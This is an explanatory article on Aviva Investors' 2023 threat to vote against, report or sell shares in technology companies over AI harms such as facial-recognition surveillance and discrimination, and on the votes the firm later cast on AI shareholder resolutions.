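# Aviva Investors' warning to technology companies over AI risks

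## What did Aviva Investors say, and when?

In June 2023 Aviva Investors, the asset management arm of the British insurer Aviva, warned technology companies that they had to protect people better against the harms of artificial intelligence (AI), such as surveillance, discrimination and job losses. If talks with a company failed, the firm was prepared to vote against its management at the annual meeting, raise the matter with regulators, or sell the shares. Louise Piffaut, the firm's head of ESG equity integration, told the press that its meetings with technology companies had become more frequent and more intense. The story came from the Financial Times. The fullest retelling is *Tech companies must tackle the destructive risks of AI* (2023), an article by the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPolitan.

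### The firm and its trade

An asset manager invests money for others, such as pension savers and insurers. It usually casts the votes attached to the shares it buys for them, and those votes, together with its freedom to sell, give it some say in how companies behave. Investors call the use of these rights and influence to improve how companies are run "stewardship". Most stewardship is engagement, in which the investor asks a company to change something through meetings and letters, generally in private. If engagement fails, the investor may escalate to stronger measures. The annual general meeting (AGM) is a regular opportunity to do this, because shareholders vote there on directors, pay and other proposals. Divestment means selling the shares because of a company's conduct, which also ends the investor's say in the company.

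Piffaut, who spoke for the firm in June 2023, was then responsible for bringing environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters into its decisions about equities, or shares. Investors who take ESG into account consider things like a company's emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board alongside financial matters. She apparently did not yet oversee the firm's votes, which could back up the warning. Global Trading's *Aviva appoints Louise Piffaut as head of ESG, liquid markets* reported a later promotion and described oversight of voting and engagement as a new part of her work. She has since become Head of ESG and still oversees stewardship, according to Aviva Investors' *Louise Piffaut*, the firm's page about her.

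CryptoPolitan reported that Aviva Investors managed more than £226 billion at the time. Fund EcoMarket's *Aviva Investors* puts the figure at about £246 billion by June 2025. The firm cultivates a reputation for pressing companies to change. Its *Responsible investment* calls it an "active owner of capital" and says it has used its voice for change for five decades. Green Start-Up's *Aviva Investors says it will target bosses who fail on climate* describes an annual letter in which the firm asked 1,500 companies in 30 countries to commit publicly to human rights, and promised to "hold boards and individual directors accountable" where change came too slowly. The letter seems to date from January 2022, when Insurance Journal (2022) covered the firm's demands on human rights and biodiversity. That would be well over a year before the firm threatened boards over AI.

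CryptoPolitan named seven technology companies in which Aviva Investors held minor stakes. Four make or design chips: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips to other companies' designs; Nvidia, whose processors AI developers depend on; the Taiwanese designer MediaTek; and Samsung Electronics, which also makes phones. The other three are the Chinese internet group Tencent; Alphabet, Google's parent company; and Microsoft, a shareholder in OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. CryptoPolitan said all seven were developing generative AI tools, which produce text or images on request. That description is loose at best, since TSMC makes the hardware on which other companies run such tools.

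CryptoPolitan presented the seven companies as holdings and reported only that the firm's talks with technology companies extended to chipmakers, so the list does not show which companies it targeted. A separate project provides better evidence of its dealings with particular companies. Sustainable Investor's *Investors to Pressure Tech Giants on Human Rights* reported that in March 2023 Aviva Investors joined a group of investors for three years of talks with Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, along with Alibaba, Amazon, Apple and Meta. The ethics council of Sweden's AP pension funds set up the project, which focused mainly on online content.

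The firm expected to make money from AI even though it was worried about the risks. In May, a month before the warning, Aviva Investors (2023) published a staff discussion in which Alistair Way, the head of equities, thought that AI's demand for computing power should help the firm's investments in chipmakers such as TSMC. Julie Zhuang, a fund manager, expected all the big technology companies to benefit over time. Selling such shares in protest would have meant giving up gains that the firm's own fund managers were forecasting, which is one reason to consider divestment the least likely of the three threats.

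### What Piffaut said and what reporters added

The retellings quote little of Piffaut's warning directly. FindBiometrics, a publication on biometric technology, reported in its *AI Update* newsletter that a manager at Aviva Investors had told the Financial Times that meetings with technology companies had "accelerated in pace and tone". The newsletter didn't name the manager, but CryptoPolitan paraphrased the same observation and attributed it to Piffaut, so the phrase is almost certainly hers. CryptoPolitan attributed the change to growing unease about generative AI, with ChatGPT as the leading example. It is unclear whether that explanation came from Piffaut or from a reporter, though it fits what she was telling other people that spring.

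The three threatened steps appear only in paraphrase, and CryptoPolitan attributed them to the firm rather than to Piffaut. Aviva Investors was "prepared to take several steps" if conversations did not bring the results it wanted. The statement included no deadline or definition of failure, and it singled out no company.

The warning also did not mention directors, at least in the versions that other outlets passed on. Both CryptoPolitan and Hill, in *Urging Responsible AI Practices to Safeguard Trust and Mitigate Risks*, a short piece for technology executives, wrote of votes against "management". According to esg.guide, management items at an AGM include the election and re-election of directors, executive pay, the annual accounts, the choice of auditor and share buybacks. An investor who votes against management may therefore be trying to remove the chair of the board or objecting to a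 bonus. Aviva Investors routinely opposes directors, and Aviva Investors (2025) reported votes against 23 per cent of director re-elections in the first half of 2024, for a range of reasons. The firm could plausibly have had directors in mind in June 2023, but the retellings do not support the stronger claim that it threatened to remove them over AI.

The firm's position on jobs is similarly unclear. CryptoPolitan reported that Aviva Investors was also looking at companies in the consumer, media and industrial sectors, and that it wanted them to commit to retraining workers whose jobs AI might make redundant, instead of dismissing them. Piffaut's request in the firm's May discussion was milder. She called for a "just transition" to a world of new technologies, using a phrase from climate policy for a change that treats workers fairly. She said companies that develop or use AI should "communicate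 their plans to stakeholders", particularly where those plans altered the need for staff. A company could meet that expectation by announcing redundancies in good time. The published accounts don't show whether the firm hardened its position within a few weeks or a reporter put it more firmly than Piffaut would have.

Piffaut had by then been making the case about AI in public for some months. In February 2023 she supported the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, when 149 investors with more than $1.6 trillion in assets asked for stronger human-rights provisions in it. She said in the press release, Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing the Significant Human Rights Risks Inherent in AI, Investors Offer Recommendations* (2023), that such regulation would supply "needed guardrails". That spring, in ESG Investor's *Striving to Keep Pace in AI Race*, she said that Aviva Investors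 had been engaging companies on human rights for a number of years, and that since AI was largely unregulated, the companies that built it rarely had to answer for its effects on people. She did not mention hostile votes or the sale of shares in either place, or in the May discussion that followed. The June warning was new in combining her existing concerns about AI with the firm's established practice of threatening boards.

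Much of CryptoPolitan's article was not about Aviva Investors, and some of the opinions in it could easily be mistaken for the firm's. The investment bank Jefferies predicted that AI might soon overtake climate change as the main concern of responsible investors. Nicolai Tangen, the chief executive of Norway's $1.4 trillion oil fund, had announced two months earlier that the 9,000 companies in which the fund invests would have to adopt ethical guidelines for AI. The article gave Sony, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom as examples of companies that had already introduced such guidelines. It also mentioned a proposed EU directive that would require companies such as chipmakers to consider human-rights risks along their value chains, from suppliers to end users. The directive may help explain why Aviva Investors was talking to chipmakers, though CryptoPolitan did not make that connection. The article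 gave no source for the claim that unchecked AI could set back workforce diversity by years.

### The date and the coverage

CryptoPolitan's article is dated 21 June 2023 and does not credit the Financial Times. FTI Consulting (2023), an advisory firm, did credit the newspaper in a round-up of technology news on 23 June. Both accounts refer to the same group of 32 financial institutions, contain overlapping lists of harms, and say that Tangen had spoken "two months ago". They therefore very probably draw on the same Financial Times report, which the newspaper must have published by 23 June and most likely by 21 June.

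Aviva Investors made its threat to vote, complain or sell in June 2023, but a 2024 statement by a coalition it belongs to could be mistaken for that warning. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which scores companies against the United Nations' development goals, launched the coalition in September 2022 to get technology companies to commit to ethical AI. It was first called the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion and later the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. In February 2024 its investors issued a collective statement about the coalition's next phase, in which they renewed and stiffened their demands and announced that they would approach all 200 companies in the alliance's ranking (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2024). No separate warning by Aviva Investors from 2024 has come to light.

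Press coverage of the original warning also focused on the coalition. All four retellings were mainly about pressure from large investors in general, and they mentioned Aviva Investors, if at all, as one member among many. The headline figure was the coalition's $6.9 trillion in assets. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) gives the same sum but counts 34 investors, while the press counted 32. The figure covers all the assets the members manage, not only their shares in technology companies.

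This emphasis changed who appeared to be making the threat. In CryptoPolitan's version, Aviva Investors itself was prepared to vote against management, go to regulators and sell its shares. Hill listed votes against management, divestment and regulatory scrutiny as things that could happen to any company that failed to address investors' concerns, which gave the impression that the whole coalition stood behind the threat. At the exchange rate of the time, Aviva Investors' £226 billion was roughly 4 per cent of the coalition's $6.9 trillion, and CryptoPolitan described the firm's stakes in the seven companies as minor. If CryptoPolitan's more detailed version is also the more faithful one, the threat came from a medium-sized shareholder acting on its own account.

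The other two outlets said even less about Aviva Investors. FindBiometrics, a biometrics publication, kept the remark about pace and tone, dropped the threatened steps, and emphasised facial recognition. FTI Consulting left out the firm, the votes and the share sales. It reported only that asset managers were warning the companies they own about surveillance, discrimination and unauthorised facial recognition, and it wrongly gave the size of Norway's oil fund as $1.4 billion. CryptoPolitan had listed job losses among the risks, but FTI Consulting and Hill did not.

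None of the four printed a reply from any of the seven companies, or gave any sign that the writer had asked for one.

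## Which harms worried Aviva Investors, and what did it ask companies to do?

Piffaut was mainly worried about harm that AI was already causing. In a staff discussion that Aviva Investors published in May 2023, the fund manager Francois de Bruin said that artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what a human mind can, was probably still a long way off. Piffaut replied that AI was already affecting society, whether or not anyone ever built such a system, and gave facial recognition surveillance as an example. She also took the larger fears seriously. On misinformation, she told ESG Investor that the functioning of society "could be jeopardised", and she agreed with that spring's open letters calling for guidance on the risks.

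### Where the harm arises

In the May discussion, Piffaut said that human-rights risks can arise at different points in a product's life. Developers can introduce bias when they write the code or choose the training data. A model trained on past decisions tends to repeat the prejudices in them, and she feared that this would worsen discrimination in recruitment, education and access to finance. Other harms come from how customers use the product. She gave the example of facial recognition in public places, where people often cannot opt out.

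An investor has to ask different questions about these two kinds of harm. A developer can test a face-matching system for racial bias and correct it before sale. But accuracy tests won't address the danger of the system being used to track protesters, because a system that recognises everyone equally well is also better at tracking them. To assess that danger, the investor has to ask who is buying the system and what for.

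Piffaut also defended the precautionary principle, which she described as meaning that nobody should use AI without "confidence the harms can be mitigated". New products are usually allowed until someone shows that they do harm, whereas this principle puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use them. She added that responsible innovation would still be possible, but she did not say who had to be confident, or how confident. Read literally, her version could have kept ChatGPT off the market. She also praised a milder approach to ESG Investor: the European Union's risk-based draft AI Act, which would ban the worst uses and set lighter rules for others. The fairest reading is probably that she meant the principle to apply only to high-risk uses, which would make the two positions compatible.

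She wanted rules to target outcomes because technology changes quickly and companies exploit the loopholes this creates. For example, lenders could avoid a ban on one method of scoring borrowers by switching to another, but a ban on discriminatory lending would still apply. However, regulators may find it hard to check an outcome before the harm has happened.

On jobs, she told ESG Investor only that investors "should start thinking" about a just transition for workers affected by AI. Her colleagues also raised environmental harms. Sora Utzinger, then head of ESG corporate research, thought the internet's energy demand could plausibly double by 2030. She doubted that efficiency gains would help much, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it.

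### From facial recognition to the AI Act

Aviva Investors had been working on facial recognition for two years by then. In June 2021 it signed the *Investor Statement on Facial Recognition* (2021), which the Brussels-based asset manager Candriam had organised. The statement had 52 signatories with $4.8 trillion in assets. According to Biometric Update, Piffaut told Reuters at the time that companies were not fully considering what the technology meant for human rights.

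AI was still a small part of her case against the industry. Three months later, in *Investors should confront the dark side of tech*, Piffaut and Devereux (2021) argued that ESG funds held so many technology shares because fund managers looked at the business model, which seemed clean, and neglected business practices. Most of the article dealt with carbon emissions, tax avoidance, founders' control of voting rights and the lack of diversity among executives. They mentioned AI and facial recognition briefly, as a privacy problem that made independent boards more necessary. They wanted investors to engage with the industry rather than shun it.

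Candriam's group sent the statement to about 60 companies, according to Candriam's *Investor Engagement on Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), and 20 of the investors, including Aviva Investors, then approached 15 companies for talks. Every company they analysed had some form of human-rights policy, but none of the policies mentioned facial recognition. Software firms, which worked closest to the algorithm, generally took the most care. Semiconductor companies took little interest in misuse, even when they designed chips specifically for facial recognition, and some thought they had met their obligations by selling to authorised customers in authorised countries. This may help explain why Aviva Investors had held its own talks with chipmakers by 2023.

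Candriam's *Terms of reference* (2021) also scheduled a decision for April or May 2023 on whether the group should escalate against some companies. That was only weeks before Aviva Investors issued its warning. The firm had belonged to the group for two years by then, but nothing on record connects the scheduled decision to the warning.

Meanwhile, Aviva Investors was asking legislators for much more than it asked of companies. The 149 signatories of Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Investor Statement in Support of Digital Rights Regulations* (2023), the February letter on the AI Act, wanted the EU to require human rights impact assessments, studies of how a product affects people's rights. Companies that supply or use AI would have to carry out these assessments from design to end use and publish them in an EU database. The draft law already required suppliers of high-risk systems to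 register there. The investors wanted users to register too, because otherwise the public could see which systems were on sale but not where they were in use.

They also asked for outright bans on predictive policing, systems that claim to read emotions, the profiling of migrants, and facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. The biometric ban would apply to both live and recorded footage, and to both police and private companies. They also wanted people whose rights a system had infringed to have a right to a remedy, and individuals and public-interest groups to be able to complain to national regulators.

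### What the coalition wanted companies to publish

The most systematic demands on companies came from the World Benchmarking Alliance's Ethical AI coalition. Aviva had close ties to the alliance, which began in 2018 with Aviva funding, according to IPE, a pensions and investment publication. Aviva Investors says it "catalysed the development" of the alliance. Fidelity International and Boston Common Asset Management led the coalition's investors, which also included Amundi, Schroders and HSBC Asset Management. The coalition has grown since the warning, and by November 2025 it had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance.

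In the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2022 *Investor Statement on Ethical AI*, the investors asked companies to disclose a commitment to principles for ethical AI "as a first step". Only 20 of the 150 technology companies in the alliance's ranking had done so. Once talks began, the investors also asked companies how they defined AI in their business, how they brought ethics into development and who was responsible, according to the alliance's 2023 progress report.

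By February 2024 the investors thought principles alone were not enough. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), they kept the original request and also asked for strong AI governance, evidence of how each company puts its principles into practice, and impact assessments, especially for high-risk uses. Candriam's facial-recognition group joined the coalition the same month.

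A company might sell software for shop cameras that compares each customer's face with a list of suspected thieves and alerts a guard when it finds a match. In 2022 this vendor could have satisfied the coalition with a page of principles. Microsoft had published six for its facial-recognition systems in 2018, including fairness, transparency, and notice and consent. The alliance's draft scoring gave extra credit to a company that wrote its own principles, committed to them clearly and put them in a separate document. The vendor could do all of this without telling shoppers whose photographs it had used to train the software.

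To meet the 2024 request on governance, the vendor would have to say which board committee oversees AI and which managers report to that committee. The request covers the whole value chain, so the vendor should also include the firms that supplied the photographs and the shops that use the cameras. Candriam's group had recommended an ethics committee that has outside members and reports to the board, and a process for dropping customers suspected of abuse.

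Evidence of implementation is more technical. The coalition left the details to each company's business, but the practices that Candriam collected give a good idea of what a facial-recognition vendor could publish:

- the source, size and characteristics of its image databases;
- the results of independent tests, such as those run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- the checks it makes on customers before a sale;
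- the cases in which a person must confirm a match, and how soon the system deletes faces it does not need;
- the way in which people can opt out.

The last item would be awkward for this vendor, because a shoplifter would be the first to opt out.

For the impact assessment, the vendor would explain how it studies the effects on people on camera. It might examine how often the software wrongly flags customers of different ethnic groups, what happens to customers whom guards wrongly accuse, and whether shops pass footage to the police. The coalition only asked companies to disclose their assessment processes, while the signatories of the AI Act letter wanted the finished assessments made public. A 2025 case study published by PRI, a responsible-investment network, contains a more recent version of the demands, which adds grievance mechanisms for anyone the technology affects. Candriam's group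 had asked for these in 2021 and reported a year later that companies had made no progress on them.

The four demands from Aviva Investors' coalition are mostly about transparency, so a vendor could publish everything requested and still scan every customer who walks in. In the AI Act letter, Aviva Investors also supported a ban on this use, with supermarkets given as an example. The difference is sensible because a law binds all vendors, whereas if shareholders push one out of the market, a rival can take its customers. Candriam's group did ask companies for some restraint, including a pause in sales to the police until strong regulation was in place.

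### When harm costs shareholders money

All these campaigns appealed to shareholders' interests as well as human rights. The facial-recognition investors pointed to bans, fines and blacklistings. The signatories of the AI Act letter argued that impact assessments would reduce a company's exposure to liability and so make returns more stable. The coalition warned of "reputational as well as revenue losses". In their statements, none of the three groups estimated the losses or named a company that had suffered them.

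The argument is sound where regulators can fine the company, victims can sue it, or customers can leave. Aviva Investors also used this reasoning outside technology. Its *Striking a balance* (2024) explains that the firm opposed the chair of the American retailer Costco over human rights, citing the risks of child labour on farms and forced labour on fishing vessels. The firm linked the risk for shareholders to a forthcoming EU directive that would probably apply to Costco. The workers were at risk with or without the directive, but it could make harm to them a financial cost for Costco.

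With AI, too, Aviva Investors was helping to create the liability that would make its financial argument true, because it was lobbying for a stricter AI Act. The argument weakens if legislators relax the rules. The Act has since become law, but the European Commission has proposed amending it. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* protests against the proposal, which the signatories say goes far beyond technical changes.

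Even where the law imposes penalties, they may be too small. Suppose the camera vendor expects £10 million in profit from a contract that carries a one-in-twenty chance of a £40 million fine. The expected fine is £2 million. A shareholder who cares only about money, and sees no other risk to the business, should want the vendor to sign.

In other cases the harm may never reduce the company's profits. If the chipmakers were right that legal sales met their obligations, a camera that wrongly identifies people harms them but not the chipmaker's shareholders. A company that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, while the workers and the state pay for unemployment and retraining. Piffaut and Devereux had described a similar case in 2021, citing an OECD estimate that governments lose between $100 billion and $240 billion a year when multinationals shift profits to low-tax countries. Schools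 and hospitals lose that money, but shareholders gain from it until governments close the loopholes.

One reply is that a large investor owns shares across the whole economy, so the damage one company does will reduce the value of the investor's other holdings. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief by an American shareholder-advocacy group, shows that investors differ on which harms would lead them to vote against directors over AI. San Francisco's public pension fund may do so when poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders". Railpen, a British pension investor, will consider it where there is "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance, whether or not the share price has suffered. The reply is strongest for broad economic damage, such as fraud that makes people distrust online business in general. It is much weaker for a person's loss of privacy,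 because that loss may never appear in any company's accounts.

Companies can also use the financial argument against investors. Several that declined to talk to the coalition said that AI risks were not material to their business. The World Benchmarking Alliance replied that materiality should cover effects on people as well as on profits, which is reasonable but is no longer an argument about shareholders' money.

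Aviva Investors has made both ethical and financial arguments. In 2023 Piffaut told ESG Investor that the firm wanted "to make investment decisions that respect human rights", which is a reason to act even when the harm is profitable. The fund managers in the May discussion talked mostly about profits, and expected AI to help the chipmakers the firm already held and, through industrial automation, Schneider and Siemens. But Way, the head of equities, thought it clearly bad that China was getting better at monitoring and controlling people with facial recognition, and expected advances in AI to speed this up. Zhuang thought interest in AI might cool in three to five years, as people grew more aware of the risks and regulation caught up. By August 2026 the firm was emphasizing money. Aviva Investors (2026) said that it had "widely supported" shareholder resolutions to improve the governance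 of AI, and that its votes focused on "financially material issues". By that standard, checking a vendor's legal risks is much easier to justify than retraining workers whom a company could cheaply dismiss.

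## How would the threatened votes and share sales work, and were they used?

Aviva Investors had already threatened boards in annual letters from its chief executive, Mark Versey, to company chairs. In the 2022 letter, according to the sustainability news site edie, Versey asked for detailed action plans on human rights, biodiversity and net-zero emissions, and wanted boards to tie executives' pay to carrying them out. To show that the firm would act, he pointed out that it had opposed board members at 85 companies over human rights in 2021.

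The 2023 letter went to about 1,600 companies. Jessop and Furness (2023), in *Aviva Investors issues sustainability warning ahead of AGM season*, reported for Reuters that the firm could also sell its shares and bonds in companies that consistently failed to meet its requirements. The full letter, which Aviva Investors (2023) published, does not include that threat, so Reuters must have learned of it some other way. Versey asked companies to look for human-rights abuses and to give workers a way to complain, but the concern was forced labour, and the letter does not mention AI. In June the firm applied the same two threats, votes and share sales, to AI. The complaint to regulators seems to have been the only new step.

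### Voting against management

A hostile vote adds little expense for Aviva Investors, because it votes at thousands of meetings anyway. Piffaut (2023) counted 4,495 meetings and 54,084 resolutions in the first half of 2023 alone. To help it handle this volume, the firm buys research from Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting. Part of that research applies Aviva's own policy, and the firm can overrule it, according to the *Annual Implementation Statement for the Year Ended 30 November 2024* (2025) of the Asahi Glass Fluoropolymers Pension Scheme, which invests through Aviva. The larger drawbacks are the use of analysts' time and the loss of the company's goodwill, since a chair who has just survived a hostile vote may be slower to agree to the next meeting.

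The votes also carry little information. Aviva Investors declined to support management in 26.2 per cent of its votes in that half-year, so a board cannot tell from the count whether the firm objected to surveillance or to an auditor's long tenure. The firm has to explain its reasons, and it usually increases the pressure gradually. In April 2024, according to the Asahi Glass Fluoropolymers Pension Scheme, it voted for the first time against the longest-serving member of the remuneration committee at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, after talks about pay. That month it also opposed the pay report and the re-election of the chair at Broadcom, an American chip company. More than 67 per cent of votes had gone against Broadcom's pay a year earlier, and the firm thought the board had responded too weakly. These votes show that Aviva Investors is willing to oppose directors at companies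 that supply the AI industry, but both disputes were about pay.

The American software company PTC did what Aviva Investors wanted soon after the firm voted against it. Aviva approached PTC about climate change in February 2022, wrote again early in 2023, received no answer and voted against the company at that year's AGM. In May, PTC committed to a near-term emissions target. Aviva's *Other engagement highlights* acknowledges that many other asset managers were pressing PTC too. Preparing such a target may also take more than a few months, so PTC could already have been working on it before the vote.

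The vote against Costco's chair in 2024 is a better guide to how Aviva Investors might act over AI, because it concerned human rights. Costco had scored zero for five years on the due diligence sections of the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, a public ranking. Those sections cover how a company finds and deals with abuses. Aviva Investors tried to open talks in 2024, after Costco had improved its public disclosures. Costco was receptive at first, but then said it could not give details of how it was tackling severe risks in its supply chains. Aviva Investors voted against the chair at the AGM and kept talking to the company. Its account does not make clear the order of the talks and the vote, or report the result of the vote or any later change at Costco.

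Aviva Investors could have treated a technology company the same way it treated Costco. It started from Costco's poor public score, asked for information, failed to get it and held the chair responsible. It said the World Benchmarking Alliance's findings also informed its votes, and the alliance tracks which technology companies have published principles for ethical AI. In the same review, Aviva Investors reported opposing 66 companies over people-related issues other than board diversity, a category that includes pay as well as human rights, but it did not say how many were technology companies.

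Aviva Investors did not define failed talks in its June warning, but its votes at three British retailers in 2025, described in its *The power of governance* (2025), give some idea of what it might mean. Shareholders had filed resolutions asking each retailer to disclose more about how it set employees' pay. The firm supported the resolution at JD Sports, which did not pay the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate based on the cost of living. It abstained at Next, which did not pay that rate either but had been receptive in meetings. It voted against the resolution at Marks & Spencer, which already paid the rate to its own staff. This is a reasonable way to reward progress, but it also lets a company soften the firm's vote by being agreeable in private.

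### When a founder controls the votes

Several technology companies have share structures that make it almost impossible for outside shareholders to win a vote. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, owns about 13.5 per cent of the company's stock but has about 61 per cent of the votes, according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"*. He holds many Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, compared with one for each Class A share. Alphabet also has two classes of voting shares.

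Suppose an investor has 0.1 per cent of the votes at a company whose founder has 61 per cent. The investor opposes a director and persuades every other outside shareholder to do the same. The founder's votes still elect the director, by 61 per cent to 39. If the investor had not voted, the opposition would have had 38.9 per cent. The investor could change the result only by persuading the founder.

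The usual reply is that a large minority can still embarrass a board. If half the outside votes in this example went against the founder, the published figure would be 19.5 per cent, and the board would appear to have won comfortably. In *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, a study for the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics, Stewart and Meng (2025) removed the founder's votes from the total for a 2024 resolution asking Meta to report on misinformation from generative AI. The resolution received 17 per cent of all votes but 54 per cent of those cast by independent shareholders. Julia Cedarholm of Arjuna Capital, the investor that led the proposal, told ESG Investor that the vote "sends a strong signal" to Meta.

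Boards sometimes act after such signals. In 2025, 21 per cent of votes went against the chair of Rentokil Initial, a British pest-control company, and Rentokil later indicated that it was planning for a new chief executive. In 2024, 31.9 per cent of votes went against the chair of the chemicals group BASF. Aviva Investors had voted against the chair over hazardous chemicals and deforestation, but admitted that most of the other opponents probably had a different complaint. It still hoped the result would make BASF pay more attention to biodiversity.

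Even a majority vote may not make a board act. In 2020, 52 per cent of votes at Woodside, an Australian energy company, supported a shareholder resolution on emissions. Four years later, Aviva complained that Woodside still lacked one of the targets the resolution had asked for. Meta's directors are under less pressure, because Zuckerberg can re-elect them every year. The French asset manager AXA IM found that Meta had made "no notable structural changes" to its oversight of privacy and human rights, despite considerable support for earlier resolutions. AXA IM responded by co-filing a resolution for the 2023 AGM and planning to vote against Zuckerberg's re-election. A minority vote can help a board member who already wants reform, but it gives a determined founder little reason to change.

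Another limit is that investors can vote only at companies where they own voting shares, which for a firm like Aviva Investors mostly means listed companies. In June 2023, neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was listed. Asset managers worried about ChatGPT could press Microsoft, a shareholder in OpenAI, but they had no vote at OpenAI itself.

### Complaining to regulators

A complaint to a regulator could be the most powerful of the three steps against a company like Meta. A regulator can demand documents and impose fines however small the complainant's stake, and a founder's voting shares can't prevent this. A complaint is also the hardest step to prepare, because an investor mostly knows what the company has published or disclosed in private meetings, and passing on what it heard in those meetings would damage the trust that engagement depends on. The company would also pay any fine,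 so the investor would bear a small part of it as a shareholder.

CryptoPolitan did not report which regulators the firm meant. The EU's AI Act was still a draft in June 2023, so a complaint would have had to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination.

Aviva Investors talks to regulators, but the examples it gives are about changing general rules. In June 2026 Aviva Investors (2026) described this work as helping "to shape policy frameworks". In September 2022 it signed a letter asking the Tokyo Stock Exchange to promote more women to boards and senior management. Piffaut welcomed the Japanese government's later decision to require companies in the exchange's top section to have 30 per cent women by 2030. The firm's support for a stricter AI Act was also about general rules. No complaint by the firm to a regulator about a particular company's use of AI is publicly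 known.

### Selling the shares

Selling is probably the weakest step for a small shareholder, though it sounds like the harshest. The shares go to another investor, and the company loses no money. The sale can hurt only by lowering the share price, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise new capital and would reduce the value of executives' shares. Suppose the investor in the hypothetical case has a $1 billion stake, and $10 billion of the company's shares change hands every day. If the investor sells over 20 trading days, its sales will make up 0.5% of the trading, which may be too little to move the price noticeably.

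Selling shares also passes the votes to the buyer, who may care less about human rights than the seller did. Aviva Investors' *Voting rights strategy* calls voting "the ultimate sanction" on management, which makes sense if selling means giving up the vote. An investor who has sold can still criticise the company in public, but the board has less reason to listen.

Selling shares can cost the investor a lot. Amazon made up 3.7 per cent of one of Aviva's American index funds in May 2024, according to the Asahi Glass Fluoropolymers Pension Scheme. If the fund had sold Amazon, and Amazon had then returned 20 percentage points more than the other shares, the fund would have fallen about 0.7 percentage points behind its index. Clients who pay for an index fund would have good reason to complain. A fund manager who picks shares has more freedom to sell, though Aviva's own managers expected AI to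 raise the value of these companies.

Selling puts more pressure on a company when many investors do it together, or when the company needs new money. The 2023 threat covered bonds as well as shares, and bonds may give investors more influence. Bondholders don't give up an AGM vote when they sell. Selling existing bonds, like selling shares, only changes who owns them, but a company that borrows regularly has to find buyers for each new issue. If enough investors stay away, it will have to pay more interest.

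Aviva Investors is not publicly known to have sold any holding over AI. Such a sale might be hard to recognise, because a manager who thinks a company is mishandling AI may sell because the shares look too expensive for the risk, and never describe the sale as a protest.

### What the firm did about AI

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had just held their 2023 AGMs when Aviva Investors issued its warning, so its first chance to vote at one of the largest American technology companies was Microsoft's AGM in December 2023. Aviva Investors backed a shareholder resolution there asking for a report on misinformation from AI. It said that AI "could present significant risks to the Company" and that Microsoft should disclose more.

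Stewart and Meng list Aviva Investors' votes on 15 AI resolutions at American companies between then and February 2025. The firm supported 12 of them, slightly above the average for the 15 European asset managers they examined.

| Company | Resolutions supported | Resolutions opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Board oversight of AI; report on AI misinformation; human rights impact assessment of targeted advertising (all June 2024) | None |
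| Meta | Report on AI misinformation; human rights impact assessment of targeted advertising (both May 2024) | None |
| Amazon | Board committee on AI and human rights (May 2024) | None |
| Microsoft | Report on AI misinformation (December 2023 and December 2024) | Report on AI for oil and gas production; report on the sourcing of AI training data (both December 2024) |
| Apple | Report on use of AI and ethical guidelines (February 2024); report on the sourcing of AI training data (February 2025) | None |
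| Netflix | Report on use and oversight of AI (June 2024) | None |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | Report on use and oversight of AI (June 2024) | None |
| Chipotle Mexican Grill | None | Report on how AI and automation affect its workers (June 2024) |

Boards normally recommend that shareholders reject such resolutions, and Meta, Alphabet and Apple all did so. By supporting them, Aviva Investors repeatedly carried out its threat, in the broad sense, to vote against management over AI. This was the mildest form of the threat, because the resolutions were mainly requests for reports, assessments and clearer oversight, and the votes could not remove any director.

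Its stated reasons were mostly about risks to the companies. On misinformation at Alphabet, it wanted more insight into "potential financial risks". It supported adding AI to the remit of Alphabet's audit committee because this clarified who was responsible without creating a new structure. Stewart and Meng print the same explanation under the resolution on targeted advertising, where it makes no sense. They also repeat Aberdeen's explanation there, so the mistake is probably theirs.

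Two of the votes seem inconsistent. In December 2024 the firm opposed a resolution asking Microsoft to report on the improper use of outside data to train AI, saying Microsoft's practices were already sufficient. Eleven weeks later it supported a very similar resolution at Apple, partly because Apple had a partnership with OpenAI, which was facing copyright suits. Microsoft also had close ties to OpenAI. The firm may have thought Microsoft's policies were better than Apple's, which would fit its habit of judging each company separately, but its one-sentence explanation of the Microsoft vote is not enough to confirm this.

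The vote at Chipotle is harder to reconcile with Aviva's stated concerns. Of the 15 resolutions, it was the only one specifically about workers, and Aviva had reportedly wanted consumer companies to retrain theirs. The resolution asked only for a report on the principles Chipotle would use to address and measure the effects on its workforce, which was close to what Piffaut had requested in May 2023. Stewart and Meng give no explanation from Aviva. Perhaps it found the request badly drafted or thought Chipotle faced little risk from AI. The vote still suggests that concern about jobs influenced Aviva's voting less than concern about misinformation did.

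The firm said little about this in its annual voting reviews. Piffaut's review, published four months after the warning, describes no AI case, although it covers only the first half of 2023. The 2024 and 2025 reviews describe none either, although the firm cast nine votes for AI resolutions between February and June 2024. In March 2025 Aviva Investors (2025) did predict more resolutions on AI, which it counted among the fields "where risks are less understood".

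In its August 2026 review, Aviva Investors (2026) mentioned its wide support for AI governance resolutions but gave no number and named no company. It also said that its support for social resolutions of all kinds had fallen to 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, from 36.3 per cent a year earlier. It supported a larger share of governance resolutions. Requests for board oversight of AI would naturally count as governance, while requests about discrimination or jobs might count as social, so the firm could have become more willing to support resolutions on AI oversight and less willing to support those on AI's effects on people. The totals are not enough to confirm this, because the firm does not say how it classified the AI resolutions.

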